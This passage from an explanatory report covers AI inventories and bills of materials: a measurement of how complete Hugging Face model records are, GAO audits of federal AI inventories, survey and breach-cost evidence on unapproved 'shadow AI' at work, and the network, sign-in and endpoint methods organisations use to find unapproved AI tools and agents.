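Agents are also hard to inventory. Friedman and Leiserson write that an AIBOM can list what a system is built from but cannot fully capture its state or behaviour at a particular moment. A program may start an agent for one task, give it a user's permissions, let it call several outside tools and shut it down a minute later. An AIBOM can list the tools available to the agent, but the firm needs logs to see which ones the agent called.

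### How complete are the records of public models?

Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing AI models, and many organisations build on models they download from it. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how complete AIBOMs are when software generates them from the information publishers provide there. They collected the records of 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 (about 3%) with more than 100 downloads. For each of these, they ran OWASP's open-source generator, which reads the model's page and files and writes a CycloneDX record. They did not fill any gaps by hand.

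The generator also scores each record out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories and multiplies the share of fields filled in each category by the points available for that category.

| Category | Points available | Average share filled | Examples of fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | File format, serial number |
| Basic component details | 20 | 81.75% | Name, version, licence |
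| External references | 10 | 68.02% | Download page, source code, research paper |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | Purpose, supplier, autonomy |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | Datasets, limitations, safety risks |

These averages give 20 + 16.35 + 6.80 + 8 + 5.85, or about 57 points. The generator then deducts 5% if five or more "important" fields are missing, and 10% or 20% if several "critical" fields are missing. The average final score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7.

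The average score of 54 makes the records look better than they are. Every model earned 20 points for the required fields, such as the name of the file format, which the generator fills in itself and which describe the AIBOM rather than the model. Metadata added about eight more points, with almost no variation between models. Roughly half of the average score therefore does not measure how well a publisher documented a particular model.

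About 73% of the records named a licence and 59% linked to a source-code repository. Only 39% named a dataset, 17% described technical limitations and 10% assessed safety risks. Almost all had something in the description field, but it was more than placeholder text in only 211 of the 97,940. Publishers who documented one thing tended to document others. Of the models with both a research paper and a named dataset, 49% listed limitations, compared with 7% of those with neither.

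Several fields were empty in every record, including intended use, ethical considerations and information about training. The study covered nearly 98,000 models, and intended use is a standard part of a model card, so it is unlikely that no publisher stated it. The generator may have missed these statements, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its limits may affect which fields appear. The empty fields are therefore weak evidence that publishers left the information out. The low but varied figures for datasets and limitations are better evidence, because the generator could evidently find those fields in some cases.

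The study measures only whether fields are filled, so a publisher who names the wrong training dataset gets the same credit as one who names the right one. Erfan and colleagues inspected 100 records by hand, but only to check that their software had copied the generator's scores correctly. The fields they counted include neither a hash of the weights nor the parent model, so a record could score well and still be of little use to the payments firm in tracing a backdoor. The study did not cover companies' private collections of models, and its results may not apply to them.

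### Audits of government inventories

Companies rarely publish their AI inventories, so the best evidence on whole organisations comes from governments. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined the inventories of AI uses that agencies must keep by law.

The first broad review, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered 23 civilian agencies. Twenty reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of these gave comprehensive information for every use, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some left out required facts, such as whether a system was in operation or still planned. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

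GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the inventories of 11 agencies grew from 571 AI uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Such growth can come partly from staff finding older systems. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, did not add 43 uses to its internal inventory until 2023 or later, although they had begun before its first public inventory in August 2022.

That figure comes from the most detailed of the audits, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examined the IRS's internal inventory as of June 2025. The inventory listed 126 active uses, up from 10 in August 2022. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% lacked a status or a stage of development. At least 10% did not name every department involved, so nobody could rely on the inventory in an emergency to show which departments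 depended on a system.

GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one entry. The IRS had developed a model to choose tax returns for audit as part of its research, and two other departments later used it to choose audits based on risk. The IRS listed all three uses in one entry because their goals were similar. GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and has its own risks. A company could accommodate both views by giving each use its own entry and linking all three to the same AIBOM.

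More seriously, GAO found uses that were missing altogether. The inventory omitted the AI that ID.me, an outside company, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including through biometrics. IRS officials told GAO they had not known the company used AI. The inventory also omitted several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. The investigators had found the rules on commercial tools unclear and were wary of revealing their methods to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested they give a general description in the main inventory and keep the details in a restricted one. The IRS accepted all eight GAO recommendations.

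The public version of an inventory can be much shorter than the internal one. In December 2024, the IRS listed 107 AI uses in its internal inventory and 49 in its public one, because agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research. At the Department of Homeland Security, an inspector general found 66 uses the department had left out of its public inventory without formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*.

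In 2024, GAO still found gaps in Homeland Security's AI inventory for 2023. According to EconoTimes, GAO found in February 2026 that the latest inventory contained the required information. But a complete entry may reveal little, as with the Hugging Face models. In the entry for Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that immigration officers use, the department answers a question about monitoring for harm to people's rights by stating that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". The entry includes no results from that monitoring and no error rate.

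The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, and its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses. Officials told GAO that they could not establish why the earlier inventories were never published, because the responsible staff had changed and the agency lacked documentation. In September 2026 the agency's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, as reported in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The classification matters because federal agencies must test high-impact systems before deploying them and keep them under human oversight.

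The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is narrower. It requires central government departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. Each record has a short summary and a longer part on the tool's owner, data, model and risks. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised slow progress, noting that public bodies had published only 33 records by January. The standard does not cover every use of AI, so the count can't show what share of systems was missing. The count also doesn't measure the records' accuracy.

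### Why entries go stale, and how automatic records help

Most entries in these inventories depend on somebody remembering to add them. The IRS requires staff to register a use of AI as soon as managers approve resources for it. Yet work began in November 2022 on a tool to detect possible insider threats, and the tool did not enter the inventory until June 2025. GAO found that 11 uses took at least a year to appear.

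Entries also become inaccurate when the organisation changes. In 2025 the IRS lost many of the staff who worked on AI and cancelled some contracts, which left an unknown number of entries out of date. The cuts also affected the team that ran the inventory, which suspended its quality reviews and accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a department because it preferred a partial entry to none. Federal guidance on what to list also changed. Agencies were told to include even simple regression models in 2023 but not in 2024, so an inventory could gain or lose entries without any change in the systems.

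AI used by outside suppliers is particularly hard to inventory, because a buyer may pay for a result without knowing what technology produces it. IRS purchasing officials told GAO that contracts often don't mention AI for this reason. By May 2025 they had not searched the agency's existing contracts for mentions of AI, although they had software that could search the full text.

Software can prevent some of these errors by writing the record while it does the work. The payments firm could set up its training job to proceed as follows:

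1. Before training, the job computes hashes of the base model and the payment history, and saves the exact version of every installed library.
2. During training, it logs any further files and libraries that the program loads.
3. After training, it computes the hash of the new weights, writes the AIBOM and signs it.
4. The deployment system refuses any model that lacks a signed AIBOM. When it accepts one, it updates the reference in the inventory.

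The fourth step stops engineers from putting a new model into service through the normal route before completing the paperwork. Erfan and colleagues describe an existing tool, AIBoMGen, that covers much of the first three steps. It records the datasets, software environment and hashes during training and signs the result.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system for secure research environments, where scientists analyse confidential data such as health records. The software, which extends CycloneDX, inspects a job before, during and after it runs. It also checks each library against public lists of vulnerabilities and uses hashes to link the job's results to the AIBOM. The paper compares the system with manual logging and an ordinary SBOM, using a model that predicts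 cancer outcomes, and reports a 63% reduction in manual oversight. The test took place in a simulated environment where every job ran inside a container, a sealed package of software. An ordinary company would probably see a smaller reduction, because some of its AI runs on laptops or with outside providers.

Automatic records can also be wrong. Radanliev and colleagues cite studies in which different SBOM generators produced different lists for the same software because each used its own rules for finding dependencies. The firm should record which tool and version it used, as the G7 list provides, and compare tools' results before switching. Otherwise, a library might seem to appear or vanish when only the generator has changed.

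A training job also can't detect that a model's owner has left the firm, but the inventory can take that fact from the staff directory and flag every entry that names that person. For facts that no other system holds, such as a service's purpose, the firm can set an expiry date, after which the owner has to confirm the entry.

The chatbot's record needs a different trigger. The provider can replace the hosted model without the payments firm training or deploying anything, so no job would run to write a new record. Some providers state the exact model version in each response. If this one does, the chatbot's code can compare that version with the one in the AIBOM and alert the owner when they differ.

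## How common is shadow AI, what harm does it do, and do bans stop it?

An inventory can't show how much AI use it has missed, so researchers have mostly asked workers directly. In recent surveys, between about a quarter and a half of workers said they used AI tools that their employer had not approved, or used AI against its policy. The estimates differ partly because surveys have asked about different behaviors, which are easy to confuse: using AI with full approval, bringing one's own tool with a manager's permission, openly breaking a policy, and hiding a use that the employer would have allowed.

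### What the surveys asked

In 2024, Microsoft and LinkedIn ran an early large survey, with 31,000 respondents. It found that 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work and that 78% of AI users brought their own tools (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*). The 78% figure is not a rate of shadow AI, because an employer may let staff choose their tools. The survey also found that 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. This figure measures concealment rather than shadow AI, because workers can also conceal their use of approved tools.

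*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. It surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The workplace results come from more than 32,000 workers. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page reports that 58% of them intentionally used AI at work, and a third used it weekly or daily.

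Canale and Soulis report that in the same study, 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools from their employer, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. They describe the last two figures as shares of employees, but only 58% of employees used AI, so the 61% must be a share of AI users, and the 44% probably is too. In that case, about a quarter of all workers (44% of 58%) admitted breaking their employer's policy on AI.

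A newer survey asked employees directly whether their employer had approved the AI tools they used. In November 2025, Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 employees, split evenly between the UK and the US, at organisations with more than 500 staff. According to *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned*, a web page that tracks the sources of such statistics, 49% said they used unsanctioned tools. BlackFog, which commissioned the survey and published it in January 2026, sells software that stops data leaving a company.

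Employees answered based on what they thought their employer allowed, so the figure can rise when a company explains its policy better, even if nobody changes what they do. The figure also treats all unapproved use equally, so someone who runs an unapproved transcription tool on a public webinar counts as much as an engineer who pastes customer records into a consumer chatbot.

| What the survey asked about | Survey | Result |
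|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI at work | Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | 75% of knowledge workers |
| Any use of AI at work | Gillespie and colleagues, 2025 | 58% of workers |
| Use of one's own tools | Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | 78% of AI users |
| Use of free public tools | Gillespie and colleagues, 2025 | 70% of AI users |
| Use against policy | Gillespie and colleagues, 2025 | 44%, probably of AI users |
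| Use of unsanctioned tools | BlackFog and Sapio, 2026 | 49% of employees |
| Reluctance to admit use for important tasks | Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | 52% of AI users |
| Use not revealed | Gillespie and colleagues, 2025 | 61% of AI users |

Many of the organisations that publish such figures sell related products or services. BlackFog benefits if the problem looks large, Microsoft sells AI assistants as well as security software, and KPMG advises companies on AI. Their numbers may still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for measurements that don't rely on self-reporting.

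Browser monitoring gives a much lower figure for regular AI use than BlackFog's survey does. BlackFog's *Shadow AI Statistics Every Security Leader Should Know In 2026* (2026) reports that 86% of respondents said they used AI tools for work at least weekly. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which draws on data from the browser-security company LayerX, found that about 18% of enterprise users wrote AI prompts weekly. That figure may be too low, because software that watches a work browser can miss a personal phone or a desktop application. BlackFog's 86% is also far higher than the share Gillespie and colleagues found a year earlier, when one in three workers reported weekly or daily use. Use grew in that year, but BlackFog's survey may also have attracted people who already used AI heavily.

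AI use in the browser data is very uneven. The top 5% of users had at least 144 AI conversations each, while half of all users had 12 or fewer, so a share of use can't be read as a share of people. Akamai, which sells security products, titled a 2026 press release *Nearly half of enterprise AI use bypasses corporate security*, but a small group of heavy users could account for much of that use.

According to the web page on the 49% figure, "roughly half" is a stable estimate because other research supports it. One example is a finding by the research company Gartner that 69% of organisations suspected or had confirmed that staff used prohibited public AI tools. An organisation counts towards that figure even if only one employee used such a tool, so the finding is consistent with almost any rate of individual use. Another example is data from the security company Harmonic Security, in which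 close to three quarters of enterprise ChatGPT use went through personal accounts. This is a share of use, not of employees. Both findings suggest that shadow AI is widespread, but neither confirms that half of employees use it.

### Did shadow AI triple in a year?

Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, publishes an annual report on data breaches. The report tracks how often employees use AI on company devices, whether or not the employer approved the tool, according to a correction on the web page on the 49% figure. Many accounts of the 2026 edition state instead that shadow AI rose from 15% to 45% of employees in a year. LayerX, for example, wrote that the use of unauthorised AI tools on corporate devices had tripled to 45% of the workforce. The web page had made the same claim before the correction withdrew it.

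Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* says in its executive summary that 45% of employees are now regular users of AI "(authorized or not)" on their corporate devices, up from 15%. The 45% includes employees who regularly use an assistant licensed by their company.

Verizon reports shadow AI separately, using records from data loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for confidential data leaving a company. In those records, shadow AI was the third most common action by insiders who meant no harm, and its share had grown fourfold in a year. The ranking counts incidents, so it doesn't show what proportion of employees were involved.

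The misreading probably began with Verizon. In the summary at the top of its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon states that employee use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45%. Further down, it describes the rise from 15% to 45% as growth in "frequent usage of AI tools", and mentions unapproved platforms only to warn that this growth raises the risk of data leaking through them. A journalist who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

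Unapproved use may still have grown about as fast as the headline suggested, from a lower starting point. Verizon found that 67% of AI users on corporate devices had non-corporate accounts. The share was 72% in the previous edition, according to DomainTools (2025). If these shares hold for regular users, the proportion of employees who regularly used AI through a non-corporate account rose nearly threefold, from about 11% (72% of 15%) to about 30% (67% of 45%).

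Use of a non-corporate account is only a rough sign of shadow AI. Some employers allow staff to use free chatbots through personal accounts, and some employees use corporate accounts for work that the policy forbids. Still, the 30% figure is closer to the rate of shadow AI than the 45% figure, which includes everyone with a company licence.

### What shadow AI exposes

Verizon examined 858,440 data loss prevention (DLP) events in which employees sent data to generative AI tools it classed as untrusted. Source code was the most common type of data, followed by images and structured data such as tables. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of the policy violations. The data left the employers' control, but these events are not evidence that anybody misused it afterwards.

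Employees in BlackFog's survey reported similar habits. Of those who used unapproved AI, 27% had entered data about other employees, and 23% had entered internal financial statements or sales figures. BlackFog also reports that 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems without approval. A connected tool can be more dangerous than a chatbot because it may hold a credential that still works after the employee has forgotten about the tool.

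### What breaches involving shadow AI cost

The most quoted figures on harm come from an annual study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research company. IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes the study. For the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon interviewed people at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Asked whether their organisation had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI, 20% said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure.

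Every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach, so the result doesn't mean that one company in five has had such an incident. A breach "involving" shadow AI was also not necessarily caused by it. For example, an attacker might break in with a stolen password and then find customer records in an employee's unapproved AI account.

The 2025 report made two cost comparisons. The first covered all breaches, including those in which shadow AI played no part, and found that they cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with a high level of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with little or none, a difference of $670,000. The second covered only breaches that involved a shadow AI incident. These averaged $4.63 million, about $200,000 more than the $4.44 million average for all breaches. IBM's summary of its main findings wrongly attributes the $670,000 difference to the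 shadow AI breaches themselves.

The 2026 edition covered 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and the average cost of a breach rose to $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the full report's shadow AI results. The share of organisations with a shadow AI incident rose from 20% to 43%, and the average cost of those breaches rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million. Data loss or compromise followed in 49% of the incidents, disrupted operations in 42% and reputational damage in 35%. The organisation paid a regulatory fine in about one in five cases.

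The $5.39 million average for shadow AI breaches is $400,000 above the overall average, but the overall average includes those breaches, which understates the gap. If both averages cover the same sample, the other 57% of breaches must have cost about $4.69 million on average, or about $700,000 less. The same calculation for 2025 gives a gap of about $240,000. The gap therefore appears to have nearly tripled in a year, while shadow AI incidents more than doubled.

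Some of that change may come from the sample, because Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, though it matches them on features such as industry and size. By 2026 more investigators also knew to look for shadow AI, which could have raised the number of reported incidents even if staff behaved as before.

A second Ponemon study, sponsored by the security vendor DTEX, covers losses caused by insiders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* (2026), negligence accounted for 53% of the $19.5 million that the average organisation lost, and DTEX said shadow AI drove this negligence. The category also includes ignored IT warnings and mistakes such as pressing the wrong button, so the $10.3 million lost to negligence does not measure the cost of shadow AI alone.

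### Why the cost difference does not show cause

IBM's $670,000 figure would be the cost of shadow AI only if the two groups of organisations were otherwise alike, and they probably weren't. Large companies have more employees who might adopt a tool and more customer records to lose. A company with weak security may both overlook shadow AI and take longer to stop an attacker.

Company size alone could produce almost the same cost difference as IBM's. In an invented example, a breach costs $6 million at every large company and $3 million at every small one, regardless of shadow AI. If 58% of the companies with high shadow AI are large, their average cost is $4.74 million. If 36% of the other companies are large, their average is $4.08 million, which is $660,000 less.

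The cost of a breach can also affect how much shadow AI the company finds. After an expensive breach, a company pays for a long investigation that may uncover AI tools nobody would have noticed after a cheaper one. Another error could make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. A company that has never looked for shadow AI may report having none, which would put some companies with a lot of it in the "low or none" group.

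Ponemon's method can't separate these explanations because it measured each of 30 factors, including complex security systems and supply chain attacks, in isolation against the average. The factors overlap, so adding up their effects would count the same costs more than once. IBM acknowledges that the sample was not scientific, that margins of error don't apply, and that the analysis left out variables that might explain the results.

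Shadow AI could still plausibly raise the cost of a breach. In the 2025 study, breaches involving shadow AI exposed customers' personal data more often, in 65% of cases compared with 53% for all breaches. Organisations also took an average of 247 days to find and contain them, compared with 241 days for all breaches, and IBM considers the extra time the likely reason for the higher cost. However, six days is a small difference over eight months, and the same confounding factors could explain it.

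IBM also has a commercial interest in the answer. Its article on the 2026 results, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), advertises IBM's data security products below the findings. A company would learn more about what shadow AI costs it from its own incidents, by recording which tool was involved, what data the tool held and how much of the investigation the tool took up.

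### The argument over bans

Samsung found out in 2023 that some of its employees had put confidential source code into a public chatbot, and it responded with a ban on generative AI at work. The ban could prevent further uploads but could not retrieve the code already uploaded. Canale and Soulis cite the case as evidence that the risk is real.

The case for a ban is strongest for data that a company can't risk disclosing even once. When an employee pastes source code into a public chatbot, the company can't check where the provider stores the code or who can read it, and may have no contractual right to have it deleted. The payments firm in the earlier examples may also have promised merchants that it won't pass their records to other companies. A ban protects the data while the company reviews a provider's terms. It is also easier to explain than a policy with many exceptions, which requires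 every employee to judge what counts as confidential.

Opponents of bans argue first that staff would get less done. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, employees reported gains in efficiency, access to information and innovation, and almost half said AI had increased revenue-generating activity, according to TechInformed. These gains are self-reported, and experiments have given mixed results. Canale and Soulis cite a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on software they knew well, and an earlier experiment in which developers finished a well-defined task 55.8% faster. Both experiments used much weaker tools than those of late 2026, so a ban probably reduces productivity more now than either result suggests.

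They also object that a ban leads employees to hide their AI use. Employees who fear punishment may switch to their own phones and keep quiet if something goes wrong, so the security team learns of a leak late or not at all. The survey results on hidden use are consistent with this, but they don't show that bans caused the hiding. People also hide AI use for other reasons, such as worry that a manager will think less of their work.

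Canale and Soulis quote a modelling study of staff who bring their own AI to work, which found that prohibition leaves risk "close to" the baseline. The study didn't observe companies with and without bans, so the result depends on the model's assumptions about how staff respond.

A ban that many people obey could still fail to reduce leaks of confidential text. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff at the payments firm try to paste confidential text into public chatbots 1,000 times a month on company laptops, and a filter blocks 400 of the attempts, so 600 texts leave the firm. The firm then bans chatbots and blocks them on its laptops. Staff give up on 400 of the attempts and make the other 600 on their own phones, where the firm has no filter. Attempts have fallen by 40%, but 600 texts still leave the firm each month, and the firm can no longer see any of them.

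If staff had given up on 800 attempts, only 200 texts would have left, and the ban would have cut leaks by two thirds. The dispute is therefore largely about how much use a ban stops and how much it merely moves elsewhere. The split probably varies with the type of data. Retyping a short email on a phone is easy, but moving thousands of lines of source code to a personal device takes effort and may set off other alarms. A ban may thus work better for source code than for everyday writing. In Verizon's records, source code was the type of data that employees most often sent to untrusted tools.

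Surveys show that many workers use banned AI tools, but not how many would have used them without a ban, so they don't measure how much bans reduce use. BlackFog, which argues that bans won't work, cites a survey by the security training company Anagram in which 45% of workers had knowingly used banned AI tools and 40% would break policy to finish a task faster. A ban that 45% ignore has halved the number of users if 90% would otherwise have used the tools, but has reduced it very little if only 50% would have.

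A company can also ban certain data instead of certain tools. For example, it can let staff use a public chatbot for published text but forbid them to enter customer records or source code. This keeps more of the tools' benefit and gives staff less reason to hide their use. But it depends on their judgement, and BlackFog reports that only 53% of employees understood how AI tools store and use what they enter.

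### Does an approved tool reduce unapproved use?

Many critics of bans recommend giving staff an approved tool that is good enough for their work, then enforcing the rules against unapproved ones. BlackFog's survey provides some support for this: 63% of workers surveyed considered it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option. That suggests an approved tool would remove a common justification, but it doesn't show that people would stop using unapproved tools.

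Other figures suggest that many would carry on. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, 70% of AI users used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. These add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both. Some of them may have had permission, and others may have found the employer's tool too limited for some tasks. Staff may go back to the public version of a product if their employer's version has an older model or a low usage limit.

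Verizon's two editions also give little sign of a large shift to company accounts. The share of AI users with non-corporate accounts fell only from 72% to 67%, while regular use tripled. Verizon does not separate companies that offered an approved tool from those that didn't, so the average could hide a strong effect at some companies.

A company could test whether an approved assistant reduces shadow AI use by giving one to half of its departments, chosen at random, three months before the rest. It could then compare the number of data loss prevention (DLP) alerts per employee in the two groups. Because those alerts miss AI use on personal phones, the company would also need to survey employees anonymously about which tools they used, whether the company had approved those tools, and what they entered into them.

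## How can shadow AI be found?

An organisation looks for shadow AI by collecting evidence of AI use, comparing each item with its AI inventory, and investigating those that don't match. An unmatched item may come from shadow AI or from an approved system that nobody recorded.

Suppose the payments firm's network logs for October show traffic to four AI services. Two services, which host the chatbot's model and its embedding model, are in the inventory. The third is a translation service that the security team approved in 2024 but forgot to record, so the firm adds it to the inventory. The fourth is shadow AI, a meeting-transcription service that a sales manager signed up for with a personal email address.

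Checking connections against the inventory by provider name alone can miss shadow AI. A developer who uses a personal account with the company that hosts the chatbot's model sends traffic to an address the inventory already lists. The firm also has to check which account and machine each connection comes from. The chatbot runs on a server, so a connection to the same provider from a laptop in the sales department needs an explanation.

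### Network logs, sign-ins and app permissions

Network logs are a common starting point because most organisations already keep them. Before a program connects to an online service, it normally looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. A DNS log records the names looked up. A web proxy, a server that relays staff web traffic, can also record how much data went to each service.

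Discovery software compares the names with a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications, according to Canale and Soulis, and includes separate categories for AI model providers and MCP servers. The software can't identify a service that the catalogue lacks.

Network logs work less well for agents than for chatbots. They show a connection to a model provider but not the program that opened it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same if they call the same provider. An agent can also reach its model through a relay, a server with an unrelated name that forwards its requests. Laptops outside the company network don't appear in the logs unless they run the company's proxy software. Encrypted Client Hello, published as an internet standard in March 2026, hides the server name that used to be visible at the start of a connection,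 although DNS lookups may still reveal it.

Researchers have partly overcome encryption by studying the size and timing of data packets. Canale and Soulis cite one such method, AgentPrint, which scored an F1 of 0.866 at identifying which agent had produced a sample of traffic. A score of 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. Such methods need equipment on the network path and a model trained to recognise each agent, and they don't identify the user. Similar techniques can infer the topic of a conversation, which an employer doesn't need to know to find an unapproved tool.

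Sign-in records cover some tools that never appear in network logs. When an employee uses a company account to sign in to an outside service, the company's identity system records the person, the service and the time. It also lists the permissions that staff have granted to outside apps, such as permission to read a calendar or every file in a shared drive. A meeting assistant with calendar access may use its own servers to fetch the calendar, without any connection from the employee's laptop. The permission usually stays on the list until somebody revokes it, so a search in November can find an app that an employee tried once in March. But an employee who signs up with a personal email address and uploads files by hand will not appear in these records.

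### Browsers, code, cloud accounts and bills

A company-managed browser can record which AI sites staff visit and whether they use a company or personal account. It can also detect when they paste text or upload a file, before encryption hides the content. It misses phones, desktop applications and agents that run from the command line.

Code scans search the company's repositories for AI libraries, addresses of model providers, access keys and the configuration files of MCP servers. A scan can find an agent before anybody runs it, and the repository's history usually shows who wrote it. However, some of the code a scan finds will be abandoned experiments, and it will miss a script that an analyst keeps only on a laptop.

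Cloud scans list the models and agents in the company's accounts with cloud providers. Microsoft Defender, for example, can find agents that staff built on Amazon's and Google's platforms as well as Microsoft's. A scan covers only the accounts the company has connected, so it misses an account a developer opened with a personal card.

Company card statements and expense claims can reveal a paid AI tool used on any device, including a personal phone. They don't show free tools, which surveys suggest are the most common kind. An entry may also name only an app store or a reseller, and it can arrive weeks after the employee started using the tool.

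### Asking staff

Only employees can provide information about AI use on every device and explain what they use each tool for. Their answers are useful only if they feel safe giving them. NCSC recommends a no-blame approach because, if an organisation punishes one person, colleagues will be reluctant to mention their own workarounds. The Australian Government lists two other motives for hiding AI use: regarding it as cheating and fearing looking lazy. A promise not to punish rule-breaking won't reassure people with these concerns, so managers also need to make clear that using AI well won't count against anyone.

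An anonymous survey is likely to produce more honest totals, but the firm can't follow up with the person who uses a particular tool. A named survey lets the firm add tools to its inventory, though fewer people will probably report them. The firm could run the anonymous survey first, then invite people to register their tools by a certain date without penalty. If 80 people report an unapproved tool anonymously and 15 register one, the firm knows that most of the use is still missing from its inventory.

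### AI features, local models, personal devices and MCP servers

AI features inside approved software are easy to miss because the product is already in the inventory. Suppose the supplier of the payments firm's helpdesk software adds an assistant that summarises merchants' complaints. Staff still visit the same website, and the monthly bill may not change. The firm can find the assistant by checking the product's administrator settings, its release notes and the supplier's list of subprocessors (the other companies to which the supplier passes personal data). If a model provider appears on that list for the first time, the firm should ask why. The firm should also record which features it approved, because an inventory entry that names only the product can't be used to tell whether the assistant was approved.

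A local model runs on the employee's computer and may not need an internet connection once it is downloaded. To find one, the firm has to scan the computer for model files, programs that run models (such as Ollama), or the network ports those programs usually listen on.

A company can't normally scan employees' personal devices, but it can see when an unfamiliar device signs in to a company account, and a network scanner can find an unknown computer on the office network. Such scanners need privileged access to the whole network, and TechRepublic's *UK's NCSC Publishes New Shadow IT Guidance* warns that an attacker could use them to find further targets. If an employee retypes a customer's complaint into a chatbot on a personal phone, none of these methods will detect it, and the company will learn of it only if the employee tells them.

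MCP servers can run on a laptop, in the company's cloud or at an outside provider. Agents such as Claude Desktop list the servers they use in a configuration file in the user's profile, so an endpoint scan (a scan of an individual computer) can find them even when the agent isn't running. Some developers put the file in a project folder instead, where a code scan may find it. Agent Detector, Canale and Soulis's open-source scanner, misses those files because it reads only the ones in the user's profile. Canale and Soulis cite figures from the security company Snyk, which sampled nearly 10,000 developer environments and found at least one MCP server on the machines of 50.8% of developers. Companies may have approved many of those servers, but a company that has never searched for them probably has some it doesn't know about.

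### The traces of an agent on a computer

Commercial endpoint scanners mostly look for products they recognise. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that its Defender and Intune products would find agents on Windows devices, starting with OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run commands and read files. Microsoft later said that Defender recognised more than 20 agents and model-running programs across Windows and macOS. For each agent, Defender records the user, the device, the version, any MCP servers it detects and whether the agent may act without approval. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, discovery requires a particular licence and computers already enrolled in Defender, and it doesn't raise alerts, so somebody has to check the results.

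How the scanner counts agents also affects the comparison with the inventory. Microsoft Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. If a developer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Defender shows one entry, even if only one of those projects handles customer data.

A home-made agent isn't on any product list. To work out how one could be found, Canale and Soulis sorted agents and related software into nine classes. They then described six layers of traces that these can leave on a Windows computer:

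- **Identity:** the program's name, location and publisher.
- **Runtime:** the commands it runs and the other programs it starts.
- **Network:** the services it connects to and the ports on which it listens.
- **Installation:** installed applications, packages and extensions.
- **Configuration:** settings, lists of MCP servers and downloaded models.
- **History:** Windows' own records of which programs ran, and the dates on the agent's history folders.

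| Class | Examples | Layers with the strongest traces |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | All except installation |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop, ChatGPT's desktop application | All except runtime |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | All except runtime |
| Agents inside ordinary code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration |
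| Programs that run local models | Ollama, LM Studio | All six |
| Browsers with agents, and AI browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Toolkits for building agents | CrewAI, AutoGen | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model and runs commands | Runtime, network |
| Supporting software | MCP servers, relays | Runtime, configuration |

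On the researchers' test computer, Claude Code left traces in all six layers. A short Python agent with similar behaviour left two traces: a connection to a model provider and a shell (the program that carries out typed commands). The computer's history recorded only that Python had run, as it would for many harmless scripts.

### The behavioural twin argument

Security software often catches unknown malware by its behaviour, for example when a word processor starts running system commands. The same approach seems suited to home-made agents, which typically keep a connection open to an outside service and run commands between messages, but Canale and Soulis argue that it isn't enough because ordinary software can do the same.

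A detector can observe two things about a program p, its behaviour β(p) and its identity ι(p). Behaviour covers things such as which programs p starts and how often it connects to the internet. Identity includes the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if they behave the same but have different identities, so that β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

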